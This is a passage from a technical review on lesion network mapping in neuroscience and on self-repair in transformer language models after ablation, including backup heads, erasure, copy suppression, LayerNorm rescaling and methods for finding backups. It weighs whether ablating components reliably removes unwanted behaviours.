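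Joutsa and colleagues describe a study of 11 lesions that happened to relieve tremor. The lesions were in different places, but all were connected to the ventral intermediate nucleus, which surgeons already targeted. A later study applied the method to people with brain damage who had been addicted to smoking. It compared lesions that had ended the addiction with lesions in patients who kept smoking, and found the clearest differences in connections to the insula and the paracingulate cortex. The resulting circuit also fitted other addictive drugs and some earlier treatment targets. Joutsa and colleagues leave open whether targeting this circuit would make treatment more effective.

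### The dispute over the maps

van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, argue that the method tends to produce much the same map whatever the symptom. Let C(i, j) be the correlation between regions i and j in the healthy brains. For n lesions in regions i₁ to iₙ, the basic version of the method gives region j the score

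map(j) = [C(i₁, j) + … + C(iₙ, j)] / n

The lesions only determine which rows of the table C go into the average. If the lesions are scattered widely, the result approaches the average of all the rows, which is the same for every symptom. That overall average is highest for hubs, the regions that correlate with many others.

Suppose a hub H has a correlation of 0.6 with each of three regions, A, B and D, which have correlations of only 0.1 with one another. Lesions in any two of the three regions give H a score of 0.6 and the third region a score of 0.1. H will therefore look like the centre of the circuit for any symptom, even if it has nothing to do with that symptom.

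van den Heuvel and colleagues found this pattern in real data. The map they made from the lesions that ended addiction had a correlation of 0.93 with a map from 100 lesions that had caused a mixture of symptoms, and of 0.71 with a map from 100 invented lesions. They also examined 102 published maps and found that 78 significantly resembled the sum of the rows of C, which has the same pattern as the average.

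The method's defenders say they knew about this problem and already correct for it. In The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, Aaron Boes, who helped to develop the method, recommends comparing lesions that produced a symptom with similar ones that did not. In the hub example, suppose lesions in A and B ended an addiction and a lesion in D did not. H scores 0.6 in both groups, so subtracting one group's map from the other's removes H. The smoking study made this kind of comparison. Askham (2026) reports in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* that two other defenders, Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, reanalysed their own data after the critique and concluded that their maps were specific to particular conditions.

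van den Heuvel doubts that extra tests can solve the problem, because every map still comes from the same table of correlations. A few broad patterns dominate that table, so even the difference between two groups of lesions tends to resemble one of them. A published addiction map that used this kind of refinement still had a correlation of 0.63 with the sum of the rows. When van den Heuvel and colleagues compared 78 maps with maps from random lesions, 70 did not differ significantly from what chance would produce.

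But some maps seem to contain specific information. In *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) moved each set of lesions to random places in the brain 10,000 times, keeping their sizes, shapes and degree of overlap. They kept only the regions that scored higher with the real lesions than chance would explain. The map for visual deficits still included the visual cortex, as expected, and the maps for amnesia and stuttering also had regions that passed. No regions passed in the migraine map or in maps from invented lesions or lesions with mixed symptoms. The main results do not include a separate test of the addiction map, so it remains uncertain whether the smoking circuit is real.

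Even a map that passes such a test only suggests a target. In *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals*, Hirabayashi (2026) points out that correlations can't show which part of a circuit causes a symptom, or whether a treatment should activate or inhibit that part. Hirabayashi proposes testing each candidate target in animals before trying it in patients.

Language models also have something like hubs, the heads and MLP layers that Li and Subramani found to matter for many tasks. A component that keeps appearing in successful ablations of an unwanted behaviour may be one of these hubs rather than a bottleneck for that behaviour. Researchers, unlike surgeons, can check by ablating it in a copy of the model.

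## Backup heads and self-repair in transformers

Since 2022, researchers who ablate one component of a model and measure how the others respond have repeatedly found that later components make up for part of the loss within the same run, even though the weights are frozen. This self-repair threatens premise 3 of the removal argument, that no other part will supply the behaviour. It also threatens premise 2, that the ablation will work on untested inputs, because the amount of repair varies between inputs.

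### The indirect-object circuit

The sentences about Mary and John that Li and Janson, and later Chen and colleagues, used come from a task called indirect object identification. A model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small does this. They scored the model by its margin, the logit of the right name minus that of the other name. Across 100,000 sentences built from templates, the margin averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

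One way to solve the task is to list the names so far, cross out any name that appears twice and give the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads that does roughly this. Some of the heads detect that "John" is a repeat. Others carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it steers three heads, called name movers, away from "John". The name movers attend to "Mary", which means they give it a large weight in their average, and raise its logit. They seem to copy names in general. Wang and colleagues calculated what each name mover would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

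Two more heads, the negative name movers, also attend to the right name but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads keep the model from making highly confident mistakes, which training penalises heavily.

Most jobs in the circuit were shared by several heads, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They simultaneously ablated the three they had found, replacing each head's output with its average on similar sentences about unrelated people. The margin fell by only 5%. Heads that had contributed little in the intact model were now raising the logit of the right name, and Wang and colleagues identified eight of them as backup name movers.

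In the intact model, four of these backup heads behaved much like name movers. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, and the last two attended mainly to the wrong name. So only about half of the backups look like spare copies, and the rest are closer to examples of degeneracy.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment while developing a method for finding backup heads. On their sentences, the intact model's margin was 2.57, which makes the right name about 13 times as likely as the wrong one. Ablating the three name movers lowered the margin only to 2.29, which still makes the right name about 10 times as likely. The same ablation raised the backups' direct contribution to the margin from 0.57 to 1.68.

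As with the stroke patients who received TMS, this rise alone doesn't prove compensation, so a second disruption is needed. Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers again and froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had been compensating for the ablation. This drop was only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added, presumably because other parts of the model also adjusted. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times the total damage of ablating each group separately.

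Wang and colleagues' circuit was incomplete even with the backup heads included. They reasoned that if it were complete, removing the same heads from the circuit alone and from the full model would have the same effect. When they removed random sets of heads, or a whole group such as the name movers, the two margins stayed close. But when they chose heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. A developer who tested only random sets would have wrongly concluded that the list of heads was complete.

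### The Hydra effect

Backup heads might have been peculiar to one small model or task, so McGrath and colleagues looked for something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball). For each prompt, they applied resample ablation to one attention or MLP layer at a time. They measured every layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred token before and after each ablation.

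McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect of an ablation to be at least as large as its direct effect, because losing a layer could also disrupt later ones. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18 of 32, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads when it lost one.

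Self-repair was strongest for layers in the middle of the model, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a middle layer adds 2 to the logit of a token, ablating it lowers the logit by only about 0.6 on average. For every layer past the thirteenth, restoration was incomplete on average. Early layers contribute almost nothing to the logit directly and mostly prepare information for later layers, so ablating them had a large total effect. Near the end of the model, few layers remain to compensate for an ablation.

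These figures cover only one token's logit. McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether the later layers also replaced other information that the ablated layer would have passed on.

### Erasure by late layers

Much of the restored 70% comes from a reduction in what McGrath and colleagues call erasure, rather than from any layer taking over the lost work. In the intact model, late MLP layers often erase, or lower the logit of, the token that the model favours. When the researchers ablated an attention layer that promoted this token, the MLP layers lowered its logit less.

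They use a toy model to show why erasure and genuine replacement look alike. Let u be a signal in the input and x the output of a component that passes it on, so that x = u in the intact model and x = 0 after ablation. The model's output is y = x + f, where f is the response of a later component.

with erasure, f = −x, so y = 0 before and after the ablation

with a backup, f = 0 when x = u and f = u when x = 0, so y = u before and after the ablation

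With either a backup or erasure, x has a direct effect of size u, and ablating x does not change the output. The signal still reaches the output after the ablation if there is a backup, but with erasure it did not reach the output even before the ablation.

Erasure in real models is partial. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds some amount to a logit and a later one cancels 70% of it. If the early component adds 1.0, the later one adds −0.7, for a total of 0.3. Ablating the early component leaves the later one with nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0, and the measured self-repair is 0.7.

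The balance between the two mechanisms depends on which layer is ablated. When McGrath and colleagues ablated earlier attention layers, most of the compensation came from other attention layers. When they ablated layer 23, almost all of it came from MLP layers that erased less than usual. At that layer, a linear fit between the lost contribution and the compensation explained 92% of the variation between prompts.

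A component that opposes another in this way is a counterweight. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair in general is the release of counterweights already active in the intact model.

### Copy suppression

The two negative name movers turned out to do something similar to erasure. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7). Earlier layers tend to predict words that have already appeared, so in a text that begins "All's fair in love and", they raise the logit of "love". When the model is about to predict "love" again, L10H7 attends back to the word and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

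To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. On ordinary web text, the head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. So the head has a regular function unrelated to damage. Removing its direct contribution changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident.

Copy suppression produces self-repair because it depends on an earlier prediction. Ablating the name movers weakens the earlier prediction of "Mary", so the negative heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change in the direct contributions of all the later heads.

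When the name movers promote a name, negative heads attend to it more and lower its logit, while backup heads attend to it less. Without the name movers, the negative heads suppress the name less and the backup heads attend to it more and raise its logit, and both changes favour the right answer.

It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. The name movers write along the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of "Mary", but when McDougall and colleagues removed this direction from the signal that reaches the backup heads, most of those heads behaved much as before. A developer who ablated only that direction might therefore leave the trigger for the backups intact.

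Suppression can also persist after ablation. When L10H7 is ablated, the other negative head, L11H10, has more left to suppress and often suppresses it. Unwanted behaviours that involve withholding something, such as refusing harmless requests, might have similar backups, though nobody has shown this from these two heads.

### Measuring repair on ordinary text

Most of these experiments used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues had ablated whole layers, which is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model and several families of models. They define self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect:

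self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

For their head that adds 0.5 to a logit, this is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A value of 0.5 would mean full repair, and anything higher would mean overcorrection. A negative value would mean that later components lowered the logit further, which Rushing and Nanda treat as breakage.

On average, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair in every family of models, though the repair was usually incomplete. In Pythia-1B, an open research model, even heads in the last layer showed some repair, which was hard to explain with backup heads or erasure. Each layer of Pythia runs its attention heads and MLP in parallel, so no head or MLP comes after the last layer's heads. Only LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, comes between that layer and the unembedding.

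### How rescaling restores a logit

Researchers often treat LayerNorm as a technicality, but Rushing and Nanda showed that it can produce self-repair by itself. Let r be the final residual stream, S the number that LayerNorm divides it by, and w the direction that the unembedding uses for the right token. Leaving out a small constant, the logit in the intact model is

logit = (r·w)/S

Ablating a head in the last layer changes r by some vector Δh, and the divisor becomes S′. The new logit is

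logit′ = (r·w + Δh·w)/S′

The direct effect is measured with the old divisor, so ΔDE = (Δh·w)/S. Substituting both definitions gives

logit′ = (S/S′)(logit + ΔDE)

Subtracting the original logit gives the total change,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) logit + (S/S′) ΔDE

and subtracting ΔDE from that leaves the self-repair:

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1)(logit + ΔDE)

LayerNorm repairs part of the loss from ablating a head only if its divisor shrinks, which amplifies everything that is left. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and the ratio of the divisor before ablation to the divisor after, S/S′, is 1.02. The remaining 9.5 then grows by 0.02 × 9.5 = 0.19, which makes up for more than a third of the loss.

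The divisor usually does shrink. A head that helps predict the right token tends to write in the same direction as other components that predict it, so removing the head's output makes the sum smaller. On the tokens where one Pythia-160M head contributed most, the divisor shrank 91% of the time with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Removing a supporting head by zero ablation can even raise the right token's logit, which is another reason to distrust zero ablation.

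Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for up to about 30% of an ablated head's direct effect on average. They warn against taking the figure literally. They used only the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most, and they counted shares below 0% as 0% and shares above 100% as 100%. A 30% average could mean that LayerNorm fully made up for the head on 30% of those tokens and did nothing on the rest.

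This kind of repair is less worrying than the others when the aim is to remove a behaviour. In the simple case above, LayerNorm multiplies every token's logit by the same factor, so it can't change which token has the highest logit. It can't return an unwanted token to first place, although it will make one that is still first more likely. LayerNorm also doesn't explain the backup heads. When Gong and colleagues kept the divisors fixed, ablating the name movers still had about 80% as large an effect on the backups' importance.

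### Neurons that stop opposing

Rushing and Nanda also examined the late MLP layers that McGrath and colleagues had linked to erasure. A small number of neurons did much of the repair. These neurons often lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model, then lowered it less after the ablation, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Each MLP layer in Meta's Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one of the model's heads, the single most responsive neuron in the last layer made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined.

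The neurons that carry out self-repair differ from prompt to prompt, which makes it hard for a developer to list them and deal with them in advance. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that did the most repair on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out.

The effects of ablating whole heads were just as unpredictable. Ablating some heads in Pythia-410M lowered the correct token's logit by the head's full direct effect on one token, barely changed it on another, and raised it on a third. At least one head with a sizeable direct effect showed no clear relation between how much it contributed to the correct token's logit and how much ablating it lowered that logit. McGrath and colleagues had found the same lack of correlation for whole layers, and Rushing and Nanda had hoped that ablating smaller components would show a clearer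 relation.

### Repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated these mechanisms and measured how they change with model size. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name in the indirect-object task. The margin falls by the contribution they removed, minus three kinds of repair: weaker copy suppression, a net increase in the contribution from all other heads and MLP layers, and the change in the final rescaling. When they ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, repair totalled 0.97 logits: 0.51 from the other heads and MLP layers, 0.32 from weaker copy suppression and 0.14 from rescaling.

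They then removed a contribution of roughly 0.8 logits from each of six Pythia models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They repeated the ablation with the main backup heads frozen at their outputs from the intact model, and again with the copy-suppression heads frozen as well. The table shows how far the margin fell, in logits, and a negative number means it rose.

| Model | Contribution removed | Loss in margin | Loss with backups frozen | Loss with both frozen |
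| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models recovered slightly more than the full contribution that Gupta and colleagues removed, while the three larger ones recovered less than half. One reason is that the larger models suppress the correct name less. Copy suppression reduced the margin by about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model, so lifting it could restore much less in the larger model.

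This is encouraging for removal, since an ablation in a larger model seems more likely to have its full effect. But the 12B model still has backups, and freezing them increased the loss by 0.30 logits, even though the attention heads' net contribution had risen by only 0.07. The positive part of the response was also spread over more heads, with 34 needed to account for at least 90% of it in the 12B model, compared with one in the 1B model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some heads in the larger model may be counteracting the backups, which would explain the small net figure, but they have not tested this. If a developer had to ablate 34 backups to be safe, it would be much harder to satisfy premise 4, that the model can do without whatever else the ablated parts do.

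Model size alone can't explain how much of the loss a model restores. The 6.9B Pythia model restored about a third of it, whereas the Chinchilla model of nearly the same size restored about 70% after ablations of its middle layers. The Chinchilla experiments used facts instead of names and ablated whole layers instead of selected heads, and either difference could be responsible. Gupta and colleagues tested only templated sentences, and they say other capabilities may behave differently.

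### Why self-repair exists

A model's robustness to ablation is odd, because nobody ablates its components in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues point out that backups look like a waste of parameters.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a technique in which developers randomly switch off parts of a network during training. The network has to work with parts missing, so it would make sense for it to develop backups. But DeepMind's Chinchilla and the Pythia models were trained without dropout and still showed self-repair. So dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, although it could still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2 small.

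McGrath and colleagues conjecture that models trained without deliberate dropout may still undergo what they call natural dropout. Training changes all the weights at once and may occasionally break a component by accident. A model with backups would then lose less performance. This idea remains untested in the work described here.

Rushing and Nanda favour a different explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, though they call it speculative. It holds that the residual stream carries an estimate of the answer, and each layer reduces the error that remains. Several heads in different layers can make the same correction. The earliest one usually makes it and leaves a signal that stops later heads from repeating it. If a researcher ablates that head, a later head makes the correction instead. Backup heads would then exist because they are useful on other texts, not as a safeguard against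 damage.

There is some evidence that attention heads do less when other heads have already done the same work. The backup name movers copy names in ordinary text, so they do more than replace ablated heads. When given the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, they began to copy names on the indirect-object task as well. Rushing and Nanda also found heads that respond to their own output. When they added one head's output to its input at three times its usual strength, the head contributed less.

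But the hypothesis doesn't fit every head. Rushing and Nanda report, from informal observation, that models don't seem to repair the loss of heads with very basic functions, such as attending to the previous token. Parts of the indirect-object circuit also have to work in a fixed order because some heads need information that others prepare, which is unlike a series of small corrections to a draft.

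Some self-repair can be explained without assuming that models learn to repair damage. The change in LayerNorm's divisor follows from arithmetic, and copy suppression is already useful in the intact model. It is unclear why negative heads form. They may curb overconfidence or excessive copying, or correct a side effect of using the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding, as GPT-2 does. The shared matrix can't be the full explanation, because McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models that use separate matrices.

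Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but later warned that many cases may be by-products of ablation, which can put a model into a state that no text would produce. For a developer, how much of the unwanted behaviour remains after ablation matters more than whether self-repair has a purpose.

### Partial repair and the removal argument

The difficulty for premise 2 is that repair may be stronger on untested prompts than on those where the ablation worked. Suppose an unwanted word leads its nearest rival by m logits, and the ablated component contributes d of that lead. If the rest of the model restores a share ρ of the loss, the remaining lead is

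m − (1 − ρ)d

With m = 1 and d = 1.5, the word's lead falls to −0.2 if the model restores 20% of the loss. If the model restores 50%, the word keeps a lead of 0.25 and still appears. These numbers are invented, but Rushing and Nanda observed variation between tokens easily this large. An ablation can therefore work on the average prompt and fail on a particular one. An adversary would look for a prompt where repair is strong or where the component contributed little to begin with.

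The average effect of an ablation is thus a poor guide to its reliability. A developer learns more from the prompts on which the model came closest to producing the unwanted word after the ablation. Even these may understate the risk, since an insult or a set of instructions runs to many tokens. Most experiments on self-repair measured the choice of a single name, fact or next word, and how their percentages apply to longer behaviour is uncertain.

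Premise 3 fails outright for the name movers, because other heads supply the same answer once the name movers are ablated. It holds up better when repair comes from erasure, copy suppression or LayerNorm. In those cases no new component has taken over, and the behaviour persists because its remaining support meets less opposition or is amplified. A developer therefore has to ablate backup heads along with the original component. But it would be a mistake to also ablate a component that opposes the unwanted behaviour, since it holds that behaviour back in the intact model. The developer would do better to ablate more of the components that still support the behaviour.

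Because repair is incomplete, premise 3 can also hold in some cases. Partial repair will not restore the unwanted behaviour if it was only slightly favoured over the alternatives, or if the developer has removed most of what supported it. Results from the larger Pythia models suggest that this may become more common with size, at least on one task.

None of these experiments retrained the ablated model, so they do not directly test the part of premise 3 about further training. They still give a reason for caution, because a backup head that restores a third of a lost behaviour with no change to its weights already responds to the right signal and writes in a useful direction. Training would only have to strengthen that head, which is probably quicker than building a replacement from scratch.

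## Whether self-repair is a response to damage, and how backups can be found

A developer who wants to remove a behaviour needs to distinguish backups, which a search of the intact model can miss if they are idle, from components that oppose the behaviour, which may be worth keeping.

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about what explains self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues attribute it to counterweights, which were already opposing the ablated part before it was ablated. Gong and colleagues describe dormant backups that become active when the usual heads are removed, and propose a method for finding them.

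### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues asked language models whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. Take a neuron whose activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner. Let m be the average of the two, and let Δ = a′ − a. Replacing the neuron's activation on the original statement with some value v then gives a dose of

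λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal activation, and at λ = −1 it takes the partner's activation. At λ = 0 its activation is halfway between the two, so it no longer indicates whether the statement is true. The dose therefore measures how much of the neuron's normal signal is left, not how much has been removed.

Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so m = 4. For the true statement, Δ = −4, and setting the neuron to zero gives λ = 2(4 − 0)/(−4) = −2, which goes past a full swap. For the false statement, Δ = 4, and setting the neuron to zero gives λ = 2, which doubles its normal signal. Zero ablation would therefore push the model towards "false" on both statements instead of removing the neuron's influence as intended.

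Mean ablation gives a dose near zero on average, but not for every pair of statements. If a neuron's two activations are close together, even a small change is large compared with the gap between them. Some mean ablations in the study gave doses as extreme as 5.1. Resample ablation with other statements from the same task is close to picking λ = 1 or λ = −1 with equal probability. Some of the variation in self-repair between prompts may therefore come from researchers unknowingly giving different prompts different doses.

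To see how the rest of the model responds, Ahmad and colleagues held an important neuron, which they call a core, at several doses and measured what later parts of the model contributed. For each part, they substituted the activation it has on the partner statement, with the core dosed there too. They recorded how far this lowered the margin of the right verdict over the wrong one. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the contribution E of most parts roughly followed a straight line:

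E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the part contributes using information from elsewhere in the model, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. A part with a positive γ, called a relay, passes the core's signal on, while a part with a negative γ, called a counterweight, opposes it.

One late neuron in the Qwen model had own = −1.78 and γ = −1.16 on true statements. With the core intact, the line gives a contribution of −1.78 − 1.16 = −2.94 logits, which is strongly against the right verdict. At λ = 0 the contribution is −1.78. An ordinary ablation study would count this gain of 1.16 logits as self-repair, although the neuron still works against the right verdict, just less strongly.

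A counterweight can also support the right verdict. When the core is given the partner's activation, its signal favours the wrong verdict, so opposing that signal helps the right one. In Gemma, swapping the core left true statements with an average margin of 1.55 logits. Overriding one counterweight as well lowered the margin to 1.08, so that neuron had been supporting the right verdict after the swap.

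### Counterweights in four models

Ahmad and colleagues used instruction-tuned Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with seven to nine billion parameters each. For each model, they kept between 478 and 598 pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly. They used only the weights to choose which parts to test, looking for neurons and directions in attention heads or MLPs whose output promotes or suppresses words such as "true", "fake" and "wrong".

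The core was a single neuron in Llama and a pair of neurons in each of the other models. Giving these neurons their partner activations reduced the total margin by 53% to 57%, a large effect for one or two neurons out of several hundred thousand. Yet in the three models where Ahmad and colleagues reported the margins for true and false statements separately, the average verdict was still right after the swap. It became wrong only when they pushed the core well past its partner activation. A few neurons can therefore account for more than half of the margin behind a behaviour, and swapping their activations may still not remove it.

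Of the 81 parts that came later than a core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Among the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold elsewhere in the models, because the parts were selected for their connection to words about truth.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the straight line by fitting it at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then running the models at λ = ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of a part's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A curve through the same three doses reduced the squared error, weighted by the precision of each measurement, to about a sixth of the line's. The line is an approximation, and it fails beyond a full swap, where the response levels off. But the response is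 gradual, whereas a backup that switched on only after the core's signal had nearly vanished would produce a flat line followed by a sudden rise.

The same parts also responded in the models before instruction tuning, so this training did not create the response. The strength of the response was partly predictable from the weights. A later part's slope tended to be steeper when the direction it reads from more closely matched the direction in which a core writes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. A developer could use this match to shortlist parts before ablating anything, but would have to intervene on each one to learn whether it was a relay or a counterweight.

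### How much of the response is rescaling?

Rushing and Nanda estimated that LayerNorm makes up for up to about 30% of an ablated head's direct effect on average. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they audited to the model's final rescaling. The 30% is a share of the logit lost when a head is ablated, whereas the 4.5% is a share of the change in one later neuron's contribution. The 4.5% therefore leaves out any boost that rescaling gives to the rest of the model.

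The 4.5% also comes from a small audit of one neuron in each of three models, at a dose far beyond a full swap. At λ = −1, the largest share was 0.6%. Most importantly, the audit used swaps rather than deletions. A deletion shrinks LayerNorm's divisor, which amplifies what is left, but a swap replaces the old output with another, so the divisor need not shrink. Ahmad and colleagues say their result doesn't carry over to deletions.

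The experiment in which Gong and colleagues held the divisors fixed is better evidence about deletions, and it suggests that rescaling is too large to ignore. But uniform rescaling multiplies every contribution by a positive number, so it can't explain a part that changes from opposing an answer to supporting it.

### Searching with the usual heads already ablated

The method that Gong and colleagues propose, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set S of heads already known to produce a behaviour. It looks for other heads that matter more once S is gone:

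1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Ablate one other head, u, and measure how much the logits change.
3. Restore u, ablate all of S, and record the new logits.
4. Ablate u as well, and measure how much the logits change from step 3.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4.

A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is. The size of a change is

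size = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²

where vᵢ is the change in token i's logit, pᵢ is the probability the intact model gives that token, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit has a size of zero, as it should, because it leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1. Ablating u lowers the logit of "Mary" by 0.1 in the intact model and by 0.5 after S has been ablated. The sizes of these effects are 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.0009 and 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.0225, so u scores the difference, 0.0216.

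Repeating this for every head takes little compute. With 48 prompts and one graphics processor, it took about six seconds for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and six minutes for the 1,024 heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

Gong and colleagues also prove that examining heads one at a time in the intact model can miss a backup completely. They imagine two heads with activations b and n, both equal to 1. Let q be 1 when S is present and 0 when it is ablated, and let the logit of the right answer be

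logit = constant + q + (1 − q)b

The head with activation n is irrelevant because n doesn't appear in the formula. While S is present, b has no effect either, because (1 − q) is zero. The two heads have the same activation, the same zero effect when ablated and the same zero gradient (the effect of a very small change), so any score based on these three measurements must rate them equally. Once S is ablated, the logit becomes the constant plus b. Ablating the backup then removes b, while ablating the other head still changes nothing.

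The proof shows that a backup can be invisible in this way, but not that many are. Gong and colleagues ranked the heads in the intact GPT-2 small by how closely the size of each head's output rose and fell with that of the name movers. This identified the known backups almost as well as co-ablation did. The result doesn't contradict the proof, because the ranking compares heads with one another, whereas the proof covers scores that treat each head separately.

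### How well the search works

In the main test, S was the three name movers, and the method had to recover the eight backups that Wang and colleagues had identified. Gong and colleagues scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Co-ablation scored 0.941. The best method that attributes the intact model's output to its heads scored 0.665. Measuring each head's effect only after removing the name movers, without subtracting its effect in the intact model, scored 0.758.

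Even with a score of 0.941, only four of the eight known backups were among the eight highest-ranked heads, and about six were in the top 20. A developer who ablated the top eight would leave half of the known backups in place.

The ranking depends on which heads are in S. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues selected the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Using these sets in place of the name movers lowered the score to about 0.40, so the backups were responding specifically to the loss of the name movers. The developer can start with an incomplete list, since supplying just one of the three name movers still gave 0.94. Adding four irrelevant heads to the correct three lowered the score to 0.74.

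Gong and colleagues repeated their freezing test on the eight highest-ranked heads to check whether these heads were supporting the answer. With the name movers ablated, freezing the eight heads lowered the margin by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 for random sets of eight. This shows that the heads' response helped the model, but not that they were all backups. Freezing a counterweight would also lower the margin, because it would keep opposing the answer at full strength. Indeed, freezing the heads chosen for rising and falling with the name movers lowered the margin by 1.97 logits, although they included only three of the eight known backups.

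Outside this test, the method is much less informative. Gong and colleagues compared its scores with the amount of repair due to each head, measured by freezing, for four sets of ablated heads and three sentence templates. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123 on a scale from −1 to 1. Of the four sets, the name movers had the highest average, at 0.204.

The method also ranked heads in eight other models after four induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, were ablated. In every model, ablating the ten highest-ranked heads as well did more harm than ablating ten random ones. But in three of the eight, ablating the heads with the largest individual effects instead did even more harm.

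### Two descriptions of the same heads

The backups in GPT-2 small already contribute a little in the intact model, and their contribution rises gradually as the name movers weaken. Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' output in steps of a quarter and measured how much performance dropped at each step when they also ablated a backup. The average drop grew from 0.047 logits to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104. The increases are nearly equal, as the straight-line law predicts.

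Even the perfectly dormant backup in the proof fits the law. The effect of ablating it is 1 − q, so if we treat q as the dose, own is 1 and γ is −1. In the intact model, the two terms cancel. They nearly cancel in one Mistral neuron, for which Ahmad and colleagues fitted own = 0.095 and γ = −0.093. By that fit, the neuron contributes 0.002 logits when the core is intact and 0.095 when the core's signal is gone. Researchers could reasonably call it either a dormant backup or a counterweight.

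So a developer can't decide whether to ablate a part from a negative γ alone. The decision depends on the sign of "own", which is the part's contribution at λ = 0. On the fitted lines, 33 of the 52 counterweights still contribute against the right verdict at λ = 0. The other 19 contribute towards it, though 16 of them by no more than 0.015 logits.

Both papers are measuring interactions, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, use the term. If "effect" means the loss in margin from an ablation, then for components A and B

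effect(A and B) = effect(A) + effect(B) + interaction(A, B)

The interaction is also the amount by which A's effect changes once B has been ablated. With more components, every pair, every group of three and so on has its own interaction term. Ablating the name movers together with their backups did 1.9 times the expected damage because the separate effects add up to 0.67 logits and the interactions add another 0.63.

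A head's effect can depend just as heavily on the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on sentences with three unrelated names, then restored the output that one name mover, L9H9, has on the normal sentence. This raised the margin by 2.58 logits. When they started from the normal sentence and replaced L9H9's output, the margin fell by only 0.29. Ranking heads by single ablations would therefore greatly underrate L9H9.

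They also measured how the effects of known backup heads changed after the name movers were removed. The table compares these changes with the slopes that Ahmad and colleagues found when they dosed two of the name movers. A positive change means the head supports the right name more, or opposes it less.

| Backup head | Slope γ | Change in effect after ablating the name movers |
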